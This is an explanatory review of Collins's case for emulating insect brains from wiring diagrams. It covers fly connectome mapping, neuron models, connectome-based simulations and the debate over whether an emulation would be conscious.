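# Logan Thrasher Collins's case for emulating insect brains from their wiring diagrams

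## What Collins proposed, and why he would start with insects

Whole-brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces its internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. Most people who write about it have the human brain in mind. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposed that researchers first emulate the nervous system of an insect, such as a fruit fly or a honeybee, then work up to mammals and eventually people. He named this intermediate goal insect brain emulation.

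Logan Thrasher Collins wrote the paper in the Department of Psychology and Neuroscience at the University of Colorado Boulder. He posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv in December 2018 and revised it until October 2019. The journal Biological Cybernetics published it that year (volume 113, pages 465–474). It is a perspective article, in which Collins argues that imaging methods, neuron models and computers developed by others can be combined into a feasible plan. He ran no experiment and built no model for it. In one preprint version his forecast was 25 to 50 years, but in the journal article he shortened it to 20 years, or about 2039. The journal version also cites several 2019 papers on automated tracing of neurons and on faster microscopy, which may explain why he grew more confident.

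### Neurons, wiring diagrams and models

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, collect input from other neurons. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, the cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down a longer fibre, the axon. At a synapse, the point of contact with the next cell, the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes that cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is the wiring diagram of a nervous system, a list of its neurons and the synapses between them. Anatomists obtain it from dead tissue, so it shows which cells can influence which others but not what any cell does from moment to moment.

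To get from the diagram to activity, a modeller needs equations for the single neuron. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is about the simplest in common use. It treats the whole cell as one point with a voltage V that obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + R·I

where I is the input current, R the resistance of the membrane, E the resting voltage and τ the time over which charge leaks away. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V. Nothing in the equation produces the spike; the threshold is a rule that the modeller adds by hand.

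The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which two physiologists worked out on the giant axon of the squid in 1952, derives the spike from its causes. Ions cross the membrane through channels, and the voltage follows from the currents they carry:

C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, the sum runs over the kinds of channel, and Eₖ is the voltage at which current through channels of kind k would stop. The conductance gₖ rises and falls with the voltage as channels open and close, and that feedback produces the spike. This model needs many more parameters, which researchers have to measure or guess for each type of neuron.

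A Hodgkin-Huxley model can still treat the cell as a single point. A multicompartment model adds the cell's shape by dividing the dendrites and axon into connected segments, each with its own voltage. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to their voltage difference. Two synapses on the same branch can then have a different combined effect from two on separate branches, which a point model cannot represent. Collins wanted to use Hodgkin-Huxley equations in every segment of every neuron.

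Detail of this kind matters to Collins because he wants an emulation, not just a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. By the same standard, an animated fly that walks convincingly is an emulation only if the modelled neurons produce the walk by the same causal process as in the real fly.

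### Why an insect

Collins assumes that a human brain emulation would be worth having, but he would emulate insect brains first. He judged that science had neither the experimental data nor the computing power to emulate the human brain, which has on the order of one hundred billion neurons and up to a quadrillion synapses, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. Collins puts the fruit fly's brain at 135,000 neurons, so the human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many.

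The second half of Collins's case for starting with insects is that they behave in interesting ways despite their small brains. Fruit flies combine several streams of sensory information and make decisions that go beyond fixed instinct. Honeybees, with about a million neurons, can count, hold memories for months and use a dance to tell their nestmates where food is. An emulation that reproduced such behaviour would therefore be relevant to learning and choice in general. The project also looked feasible, because researchers had already imaged an entire fly brain with an electron microscope, and Collins roughly estimated that existing supercomputers could supply the computing required.

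Collins proposed a "virtual insect", a biologically realistic model of the whole nervous system in a more approximate model of the body. Its behaviour should closely resemble the living animal's. He set no numerical standard for how closely, so the 2039 forecast will be hard to score unless the result is a clear success or failure.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives reason to doubt that a small brain is a feasible one to emulate. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published a first wiring diagram of them in 1986. A guide that accompanies the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) repeats a common complaint that there is little hope of emulating anything bigger when there is still no convincing digital worm. *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, a later, undated roadmap article by Collins, describes the troubles of OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011.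 The project had no direct recordings for most of the worm's ion channels, so it used data on related channels from other species and tuned the parameters to fit. Collins reports that a group around the neuroscientists Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording attributes the project's shortfall to this lack of data. If they are right, the number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. An insect project needs the same kind of measurements for about 450 times as many cells.

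Earlier efforts that started with mammalian brains support Collins's case for starting with insects. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade, later took on related goals. It produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected. Collins objected that its models filled in typical connections between cell types instead of using the measured wiring of an actual brain. Wiring measured across a whole brain was available only for small animals, if at all.

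Zanichelli and colleagues now recommend much the same sequence. They would collect structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, find out which details an emulation needs, and use validated small emulations to justify the large investments needed to emulate mammal brains. Collins is among the many experts they thank for advice, so their endorsement is not wholly independent, but it does show that his ordering is now mainstream in the field.

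### What he expected a virtual insect to bring

Virtual brains appeal to neuroscience because an experimenter could switch on or silence any neuron, part of a neuron or population of neurons, and watch the effects everywhere else. Collins also pointed to medicine, where fruit flies already serve as models of intellectual disability and Alzheimer's disease. The medical use fits less well with his plan, because he suggested that the simulations may not need to follow individual biomolecules. A model without them could show what a damaged circuit does, but not much about how a disease damages it.

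In robotics, Collins could cite engineers who had already built walking and flying machines on insect principles, and a group that had used a dragonfly's target-tracking circuit to design a robot that follows moving objects. That group needed only the one circuit, so its work is a good argument for studying insect circuits but a weaker one for emulating whole insects.

He had larger hopes for artificial intelligence. He called the systems of 2018 "savants", each good at one task, such as chess or image recognition, but not at others. Insects cope with a varied world using very few neurons, so he thought their circuits might make AI more versatile, and engineers might transplant those circuits even before fully understanding them. He cautioned that this depends on how modular insect brains are, since their modules communicate a good deal with one another.

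Versatile AI has instead come from very large neural networks, which developers train to predict text and other data, then refine with human ratings and rewards for completing tasks. The units of these networks only loosely resemble biological neurons, and nobody copied their wiring from an insect. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* judges that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. This part of the paper was wrong about where general-purpose AI would come from, though insect circuits may still be useful in machines that have to be tiny and run on very little power.

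The most important benefit in Collins's argument is political. He expected a working insect emulation to "galvanize" scientists, businesspeople and policymakers, because human emulation would no longer look too ambitious to fund. The field has stayed small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even if people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are counted. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the work as siloed across decentralized academic labs.

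These figures do not refute Collins's prediction, which was about what would happen after a success, because nobody has yet built the virtual insect he described. They do show that complete fly connectomes and partial brain models have not been enough to attract many people. In the later roadmap, Collins still wants to emulate small animals first, as milestones that keep the wider scientific community interested, but he now seems to think that emulating a mouse is what could galvanize the effort to emulate a human brain.

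### Whether a virtual insect would be conscious

Collins ended the paper with an ethical argument. If a biologically accurate emulation reproduces an insect's behaviour, he wrote, it "may very well exhibit consciousness". Starting with insects would therefore give people a chance to work out rules for treating emulated minds before anyone emulates a human. Otherwise, people might dismiss an emulated human as a mere program and subject it to experiments that make it suffer. Collins based the claim about consciousness on substrate independence, the view that the same information processing gives the same experience in any material, whether "neuromorphic silicon or biological neurons". He acknowledged that this view may be false, but argued that integrated information theory makes it more credible.

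That theory, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as unity, and derives from them what a physical system needs in order to have experiences. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how far a system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate Φ, one divides the system at the cut that makes the least difference and measures how much of that constraint is lost. A set of elements at which Φ reaches a local maximum is called a "complex", and according to the theory only complexes are conscious.

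Collins cites *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which contains an example that counts against his argument. It compares two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs over at least four time steps. The first has feedback connections, and its elements form a complex with a Φ of 0.76. The second has many more elements and stores past states in chains that only pass signals forward. No element in it can affect its own causes, so it forms no complex. According to integrated information theory, the first network has some experience and the second is a "zombie" with none.

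A defender of Collins could reply that he wrote of equivalent information processing, which is more than equal behaviour, and that an emulation copies the inner workings as well. Tononi and Koch (2014) had already addressed that case in *Consciousness*. They imagine a computer that simulates the biophysics of the synapses, axons and neurons in a human brain, and conclude that even this machine "would experience next to nothing". They reason that a simulated Φ confers no consciousness, just as a simulated star does not bend the space around the computer. On their view, consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical machine. Because each transistor connects to only a few others, they suspect that the computer would break up into a great many tiny complexes, each with a very low Φ.

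Tononi and his collaborators have kept to this position. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without replicating our experience. Tononi's most recent statement, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), is about language models, not emulations, but it too denies that intelligence alone is enough for experience. A critical essay from outside the group, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), had already pointed out that Tononi's theory implies that functionalism about consciousness is false. Collins's version of substrate independence is a form of functionalism.

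He was right that the theory does not require living tissue. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, accept that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure closely resembled that of a natural brain. A neuromorphic chip with a separate physical circuit for each neuron, and physical connections between those circuits, might meet this condition. SpiNNaker, the neuromorphic machine Collins discusses, runs its neuron models as software on many conventional processor cores, so it would probably come no closer to meeting the condition than any other digital computer.

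So the theory does not support Collins on the kind of emulation he mostly had in mind, a program on a supercomputer. Tononi and Koch think consciousness is probably widespread among animals, in varying degrees, so a living fly may well feel something while its digital emulation would feel almost nothing. If so, moving experiments from flies to virtual flies would reduce suffering.

How much this should worry Collins depends on how far one trusts integrated information theory, and there is reason for caution. Oizumi and colleagues concede that nobody can carry out the theory's full calculation for systems of more than about a dozen elements, so every verdict on a fly brain or a supercomputer is an extrapolation. Some other theories would have supported his case better. They tie consciousness to mechanisms that select information and distribute it for further processing, and the Open Encyclopedia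 of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes that conventional computers could apparently implement these. On such a theory, a faithful virtual insect might be conscious if the real one is, and Collins could argue for early rules without relying on integrated information theory. In his later roadmap, he also asks for a thorough examination of the ethics before anyone runs psychiatric experiments on an emulated rat, which he calls "potentially sentient".

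## Mapping the wiring: from the 2019 proposal to the hemibrain, FlyWire and later maps

Collins's proposal starts with imaging a whole insect brain in enough detail to follow every branch of every neuron and find the synapses. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, put the finest branches in the fruit fly brain at about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and some at only 15. An ordinary light microscope blurs neighbouring branches of that size together. Collins compared electron microscopy, expansion microscopy and X-ray microtomography as possible alternatives.

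### Three ways to image a brain

Electron microscopy uses a beam of electrons instead of light. Technicians fix the brain chemically, soak it in heavy metals that darken the cell membranes, and set it in hard resin. They then either cut the block into thousands of thin sections and image each one, or use an ion beam to shave off a few nanometres at a time and image each fresh surface. Software stacks the images into a three-dimensional volume. Each pixel covers 4 to 8 nanometres of tissue, which is fine enough to show the neurons' thin branches and synapses.

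Collins thought the method impressive but slow. His main example was the first complete set of images of an adult fly's brain, which Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues published in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster* (2018). They cut the brain of one female into 7,062 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, and imaged 7,050 of them. At roughly seven minutes a section, that would take 34 days without a break, which is the "more than a month" in Collins's paper. The real work took longer because each metal grid held only three sections, and changing grids and marking the area to photograph took about ten minutes each time. According to Zheng and colleagues, this cut the microscope's effective speed from 50 million to 27 million pixels a second. A single machine would therefore have needed about two months, on top of three weeks of cutting.

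Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue itself. Researchers infuse the brain with a polymer that carries fluorescent labels for chosen molecules, then make the polymer swell. The tissue expands in proportion, so a light microscope can separate features that were previously too close together. The treatment also makes the tissue partly transparent, so it does not need to be sliced. Collins cited a 2019 experiment in which Gao and colleagues imaged whole fly brains in two to three days, at a resolution of 60 × 60 × 90 nanometres, with labels on the dopamine neurons and on the release sites of synapses. He expected the method to keep contributing to insect connectomes, and he doubted that electron microscopy would be the most efficient choice for studies that compare many brains.

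X-ray microtomography works like a hospital CT scan. Researchers stain the sample with heavy elements, rotate it in an X-ray beam and compute a three-dimensional image from the views. A scan takes hours and leaves the sample intact. Collins called the method "powerful and largely unexploited" and thought it could produce connectomes quickly once software could trace neurons automatically. But the scan he cited, of one hemisphere of a fly's brain, had a resolution of 600 to 800 nanometres, more than ten times the width of a typical fine branch. Software cannot trace branches that the image does not show, so resolution was a bigger obstacle than he allowed.

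### From images to connectomes

When Collins's paper came out in 2019, nobody had a connectome of the adult fly brain. Researchers had mapped a few small regions, such as one lobe of the mushroom body, which the fly needs to learn smells. Scheffer and colleagues published the hemibrain in 2020, and FlyWire, the first connectome of the whole adult brain, followed in 2024. Collins did have the Zheng images and the results of a first attempt to divide them into separate neurons with software. The software broke many neurons into pieces, but he noted that people could repair these breaks about ten times faster than they could trace the neurons by hand.

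FlyWire came from those same images. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team realigned the images, used a neural network to find the boundaries between cells, and put the result online for correction. Fly researchers, paid proofreaders and volunteers recruited from an online brain-mapping game then made about three million edits. At an average of 79 seconds an edit, the team estimates the labour at 33.1 person-years of 2,000 hours. That is about 28.5 minutes for each of the 139,255 neurons. Some contributors also noticed that cells known to favour one side of the brain appeared on the other, which revealed that the original images were mirror-reversed. The team corrected the labels but could not flip the images.

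The hemibrain team used the ion-beam method. They cut a fly's brain into slabs 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick with a heated diamond knife, losing only about 30 nanometres between slabs, and imaged 13 of them. The resulting map covers about half of the central brain and little of the optic lobes, which process vision. Proofreading its roughly 25,000 neurons took more than 50 person-years, or about four hours per neuron assuming the same working year. FlyWire's figure is much lower, partly because many of its neurons have shorter branches. More than half of them lie entirely in the visual areas, and an average optic lobe neuron has 0.69 millimetres of branches, compared with 2.13 in the central brain.

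Two later maps add the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and cord of a female fly in a dataset called BANC. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a male. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the journal *Cell* in 2026.

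| Map | Coverage | Neurons | Chemical synapses | Imaging method | Proofreading (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (Scheffer and colleagues) | About half the central brain, female | About 25,000 | About 20 million | Ion beam | Over 50 |
| FlyWire (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | Whole brain, female | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | Thin sections | 33 |
| BANC (Bates and colleagues) | Brain and nerve cord, female | 155,916 | On the order of 100 million (general figure for the fly) | Thin sections | 38.6 |
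| Male (Berg and colleagues) | Brain and nerve cord, male | 166,691 | 312 million detected receiving sites | Ion beam | 44 |

If a work year is 2,000 hours, as FlyWire assumes, BANC took about 30 minutes of proofreading per neuron and the male map about 32. Labour per neuron fell sharply between the hemibrain and FlyWire and has hardly changed since. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, over a longer period, the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 in the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

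The synapse totals are not directly comparable. FlyWire's software detected about 130 million synapses, and the 54.5 million in the table are those with a proofread neuron on both sides. In the male map, 40.1% of detected synapses, or about 125 million, meet that condition. In BANC, only 18% do. Most of the unassigned synapses are on thin end twigs that the software failed to join to their neurons.

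In FlyWire, 44.7% of the receiving sites belong to a known neuron, and raising that share would take a lot more proofreading. Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that reaching just 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 further fragments. They are confident that they have nearly all connections of ten or more synapses. They are less sure of the weaker ones, and for most analyses they ignore any with fewer than five synapses. The anatomy cannot show whether an emulation could do without these weak connections.

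### Why the nerve cord matters

Collins's virtual insect requires the entire nervous system, so FlyWire alone is not enough. The motor neurons that drive the legs and wings are in the nerve cord. About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals there from the brain, but FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so it does not show which cells receive them. A model built on FlyWire could predict that a descending neuron fires, but not what the legs then do.

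Researchers already had connectomes of the nerve cord, but these came from different flies than the brain maps. To join the two, they had to recognise the same neuron on both sides of the neck by its shape, and Bates and colleagues report that this had worked for only a minority of the connecting neurons. In BANC and the male map, each of these neurons runs unbroken from end to end.

The nerve cord does more than relay signals. Bates and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other, and found that the strongest influences on motor neurons and hormone-releasing cells come mainly from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Long-range neurons link these short feedback loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation provide higher-level control. If that is right, a brain without a cord lacks many of the circuits it normally controls. The estimate comes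 from the wiring and a simplified, linear model of how signals spread, so recordings of neural activity could still change these conclusions.

BANC also identifies the muscles that many motor neurons drive and the sense organs that many sensory neurons come from, which a modeller needs to attach a simulated body. But the imaged sample did not include the lamina, the first stage of processing behind the eye, so BANC lacks about 9,400 neurons. FlyWire includes them, so a complete model of a female fly would still have to combine data from two animals.

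### How the three methods have fared

Electron microscopy, the method Collins thought hard to scale, produced all four maps, though it remained slow. Berg and colleagues ran seven ion-beam microscopes for 13 months, more than seven years of machine time, to image a sample only modestly larger than the one Zheng's group had imaged in a few months. Laboratories accepted long imaging runs because they could add machines and because cleaner images reduce human labour later. Collins saw that tracing took many person-hours, but he compared the methods mostly on imaging time, which turned out to matter less.

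His doubt about comparing brains also looks mistaken now, at least for small numbers of brains. Berg and colleagues compared their male map with the female maps and found 7,205 cell types that look the same in both sexes, 114 that differ in shape, 262 found only in the male and 69 only in the female. Comparing dozens of flies this way would still be very expensive.

Expansion microscopy has matured, though none of these connectomes was made with it. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may scale to mammalian brains more cheaply than electron microscopy. One reason is barcoding, in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins. Software can then match severed pieces of the same cell by their labels, which would reduce proofreading. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) write in *Connectomes* that such advances, together with better electron microscopy and software, are beginning to make whole-brain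 mapping feasible at scale. Collins may therefore prove right about expansion microscopy, but later than he expected and perhaps in a bigger animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues still class X-ray imaging as an emerging technology, but electron microscopy projects have used it to inspect their samples. Zheng and colleagues scanned their resin blocks with X-rays to pick an undamaged brain before cutting, and the hemibrain team scanned each slab to check its quality.

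Collins was right to worry about bigger insects. No complete honeybee connectome seems to exist. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, calls the map of the male fly's brain the largest brain map to date, and a honeybee has about six times as many neurons as that fly. Kyllmann and Keesey's survey of mapped animals includes worms, a sea squirt larva and pieces of octopus, zebra finch and mouse brain, but no insect larger than a fruit fly. At half an hour per neuron, proofreading a honeybee's million neurons would take 250 person-years, and more if its neurons have longer branches.

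### What the maps leave out

All four fly maps record only chemical synapses. Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, are hard to see with an ion-beam microscope, and Scheffer and colleagues could not detect them at the resolution they used. Dorkenwald and colleagues hope that sharper images will reveal them, as in the worm, whose connectome includes them. For now, a fly emulation built from these maps lacks gap junctions.

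The wiring diagrams also lack the ion channels that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations depend on. An electron micrograph shows a neuron's membrane but not which channels it contains. It can even be unclear whether a neuron fires spikes. Some fly neurons signal with smooth changes of voltage instead, and a few switch between the two, with no obvious sign in their anatomy.

The images also don't show how strong a synapse is. Fly researchers use the number of synapses between two neurons as a stand-in, which is more reasonable than it would be in a mammal because fly synapses vary less in size. But Dorkenwald and colleagues point to evidence that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one. The types of receptor on the receiving neuron, which help determine a synapse's effect, are also mostly invisible in the images. A single map cannot show how synapses change as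 the fly learns.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and signalling peptides, change how whole circuits respond. A map can often show which cells release them, but not how much was present, which cells had receptors for them, or what state the circuit was in as a result.

The transmitter is the one molecular feature that researchers have learned to identify from the images. Collins had hoped that electron microscopy would sometimes show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. People mostly cannot see this by eye, and Scheffer and colleagues found no obvious visual difference in the fly. But Eckstein and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish six transmitters, using image patches around the synapses of 3,025 neurons whose transmitter was already known. It correctly identifies the transmitter for 87% of single synapses, and for 94% of neurons when its predictions for all of a neuron's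 synapses are combined. Bates and colleagues have since extended the approach to eight transmitters.

A 6% error rate across all of FlyWire would still mean more than 8,000 neurons labelled with the wrong transmitter. Modellers usually treat GABA and glutamate as inhibitory in the fly and acetylcholine as excitatory, so confusing GABA with glutamate would do little harm. The vote also assigns each neuron only one of the six transmitters, although some fly neurons release more than one.

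Collins also argued that a model of the whole network has to include the type of synapse joining each pair of neurons and other molecular details. He suggested marking these with fluorescent antibodies in expanded tissue or with X-ray contrast agents. Antibodies might, for example, identify the neurons that do not spike. I think this was the soundest part of his section on imaging.

 The maps that arrived carry none of these labels, because the teams prepared their samples to make membranes and synapses stand out.

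Modellers can fill some of the gaps with measurements from other flies, since the same cell types recur from one animal to the next. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that FlyWire and the hemibrain largely agree on the number of cells of each type and on the strong connections. They suggest combining the wiring with emerging data on which ion channels and receptors each cell type produces. The mushroom body's principal neurons, which a fly needs to learn and remember smells, are an exception because their wiring varies considerably between individuals.

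## Turning the wiring into a model of neural activity: how much detail is needed

To simulate neural activity from a connectome, a modeller has to add equations for the cells and synapses and find values for any parameters that the images do not show. Collins wanted detailed equations. Since then, several groups have found that very simple ones predict a good deal of what happens in living flies, so it is no longer obvious that an emulation needs all the detail he asked for.

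### Collins's recipe

Once every segment, or compartment, of every neuron has its Hodgkin-Huxley equations, Collins would write the connections between neurons as a directed matrix. This is a table with one row and one column per neuron, and it has separate entries for the connection from neuron A to neuron B and the connection from B to A. For FlyWire's 139,255 neurons, the table has about 19 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

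Collins proposed inferring each synapse's strength from anatomy. His evidence was that the volume of a dendritic spine, a small bulge that receives a synapse, correlates strongly with the synapse's effect. That evidence comes from mammals, and fly modellers mostly count synapses instead.

To model learning, Collins suggested rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the timing of spikes on its two sides, with extra terms for inputs that arrive together. He would also include dendritic spikes, which can occur in one branch of a neuron without the whole cell firing. For chemical signals and for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, he suggested equations for how a substance's concentration changes as it spreads and reacts. Finally, researchers would compare the virtual insect with real ones, correct the model and repeat. Collins did not explain how they would know which of the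 model's many parameters to correct.

Collins allowed for models simpler than the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, as long as they represented dendrites realistically. He cited a model by Ujfalussy and colleagues in which each part of the dendritic tree is a unit that adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Once fitted to a detailed multicompartment model, it behaved very similarly.

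Collins was stricter about wiring. He thought others could learn from the Human Brain Project, which already ran large networks of multicompartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, but he doubted that a network with typical connections instead of measured ones could reproduce behaviour accurately. In support he cited Flysim, an early model of the fly brain described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*. It had 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses, whose positions the software estimated from the neurons' shapes. It was less prone to runaway activity than a version with shuffled connections, and its neurons fired in more varied patterns.

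### The equation for one compartment

In a multicompartment model, the voltage Vᵢ of compartment i obeys

Cᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) − Σₖ gₖmₖhₖ(Vᵢ − Eₖ) − Σₛ gₛ(t)(Vᵢ − Eₛ) + Σⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)/Rᵢⱼ

Here t is time and Cᵢ is the compartment's capacitance, so the left side is the net current that charges the membrane. The first term on the right is the leak, with conductance g_L, which pulls the voltage towards E_L. The second adds up the currents through each kind k of voltage-gated channel, with Eₖ as in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation for a single point, but gₖ is now the conductance with all channels of that kind open. mₖ and hₖ lie between 0 and 1: mₖ measures how far the channels have activated, and hₖ how far they have avoided inactivation, a separate process that shuts many channels soon after they open. (Many versions raise mₖ to a power.)

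The third term covers the synapses s on the compartment. The conductance gₛ(t) rises briefly after each spike in the sending neuron, and Eₛ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls. The last term is the current from each neighbouring compartment j, at voltage Vⱼ, through the resistance Rᵢⱼ between them. The gates need equations of their own, such as

dmₖ/dt = (m∞(Vᵢ) − mₖ)/τₘ(Vᵢ)

where m∞ is the value at which mₖ would settle if the voltage stayed put, and τₘ is how long it takes to approach that value. The equation for hₖ has the same form.

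Electron microscopy supplies the shape of the compartments and the positions of the synapses, but most of the rest is unknown. If a cell has five kinds of voltage-gated channel, each spread evenly over its membrane, each kind needs a density, a midpoint and a steepness for both activation and inactivation, and at least two time constants. That is at least seven numbers per kind, or 35 for all five. Reversal voltages for sodium and potassium and four passive properties of the cell bring the total to at least 41. Berg and colleagues' comparison of the sexes implies about 7,400 cell types in a female fly's brain and nerve cord, so a modeller who fitted every type separately would need about 300,000 numbers, not counting those for synapses.

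Some of these can be shared between cells. Vieira, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations*, count only about 25 fly genes for voltage-gated channels. Each gene has several variants, but a laboratory can measure once how a variant opens and closes, then reuse the result in every cell that has it. Researchers still have to find the number and location of the channels for each cell type separately.

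For a single cell with good recordings, a model can help locate the ion channels. Günay and Prinz (2014), in *Estimation of spike initiation zone and synaptic input parameters*, modelled a fly motor neuron from its traced shape. Electrodes record from the cell body, but the spikes start elsewhere. They searched for channel positions that reproduced the recordings and predicted that spikes begin far out on the main axon. Collins cited a later version of this work as evidence that multicompartment models can make predictions. In 2022, Higuchi and colleagues applied Hodgkin-Huxley equations to part of the fly brain, but the best-known model of the whole brain uses much simpler neurons.

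### What simple neurons can predict

Collins wrote that integrate-and-fire neurons are "almost certainly" too simplified to be realistic enough. This is the most contestable claim in his method, and some of his own examples counted against it. Flysim used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as did a model of the honeybee's smell pathway whose results agreed with how bees learn to tell odours apart.

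Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested the claim on a much larger scale. They modeled 127,400 FlyWire neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire points, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and a threshold of −45. When a neuron fires, it pushes each target's voltage up or down, depending on the neuron's predicted transmitter, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. They took every constant from earlier work except the push per synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. At that value, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, fired at about 80% of its maximum when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. Because the push fades faster than the membrane responds, the voltage changes by only about 0.04 millivolts per synapse, so a resting neuron fires when roughly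 160 synapses are active at once.

Experiments had already linked ten cell types to sugar and feeding, and the model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar. It did less well at predicting their roles, identifying eight of the ten as able to trigger MN9 and three of the five that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would suppress feeding, though earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low salt. When the team switched these neurons on with light, flies extended their proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

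The measured wiring was essential. Sugar input activated MN9 in every simulation with the measured connection strengths, but in only one of 100 after the team shuffled them.

Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had fitted the constant to feeding. The model identified the main cells of the known antennal grooming circuit, starting from touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. It also predicted that one group of these neurons, JO-F, would barely activate a key cell, aBN1, despite having 78 synapses onto it, while another group with 103 would activate it strongly. Imaging in living flies confirmed both predictions. Counting direct synapses would not have predicted this difference, which in the model comes from three inhibitory neurons between JO-F and aBN1.

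Of the 164 predictions that the team could check in flies, 91% were right. This makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because 106 of the predictions were about whether switching on a cell type with light would make the proboscis extend, and only 14 cell types did. Always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 87% of these 106. The model was right for 95%, finding ten of the 14 and wrongly predicting an effect for one other cell type. It was right on 84% of the remaining predictions, which is still impressive for a model with one fitted number.

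The model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. This is probably because no neuron in the model fires without input, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself changes nothing. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate either.

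*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) also used simplified neurons, but let cell types differ. The team modelled 64 cell types in the fly's motion-vision pathways by repeating measured local wiring across a hexagonal grid, which gave 45,669 neurons. Like many real neurons in this part of the brain, the model neurons do not spike. Each cell type has its own resting voltage and time constant, and each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse, giving 734 unknowns. The team set these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips, without using any neural recordings.

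They trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of these ten was correct about whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments. The networks also predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them do not detect direction. They wrongly predicted how one input cell, Tm4, responds to brief flashes.

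The light and dark preferences came mostly from the wiring, since networks with the right connections and random values for the unknowns also predicted them well. Direction preferences were harder to predict and required both the detailed wiring and the training. When Lappalainen and colleagues gave the networks only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, the predictions were poor even after training. This result supports Collins's criticism of the Human Brain Project. But the successful networks also used a kind of typical wiring, with the same pattern repeated across the eye, which works because the optic lobe is so regular.

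Training did not always give the simulated cells the right preferences. Real T4c cells prefer upward motion, but the simulated ones preferred upward motion in some of the 50 networks, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The networks with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the film clips, but by less than half a percent compared with those that preferred downward motion. Constraining a model with both wiring and a task can therefore leave more than one plausible mechanism, and the team suggests using a few recordings to choose between them.

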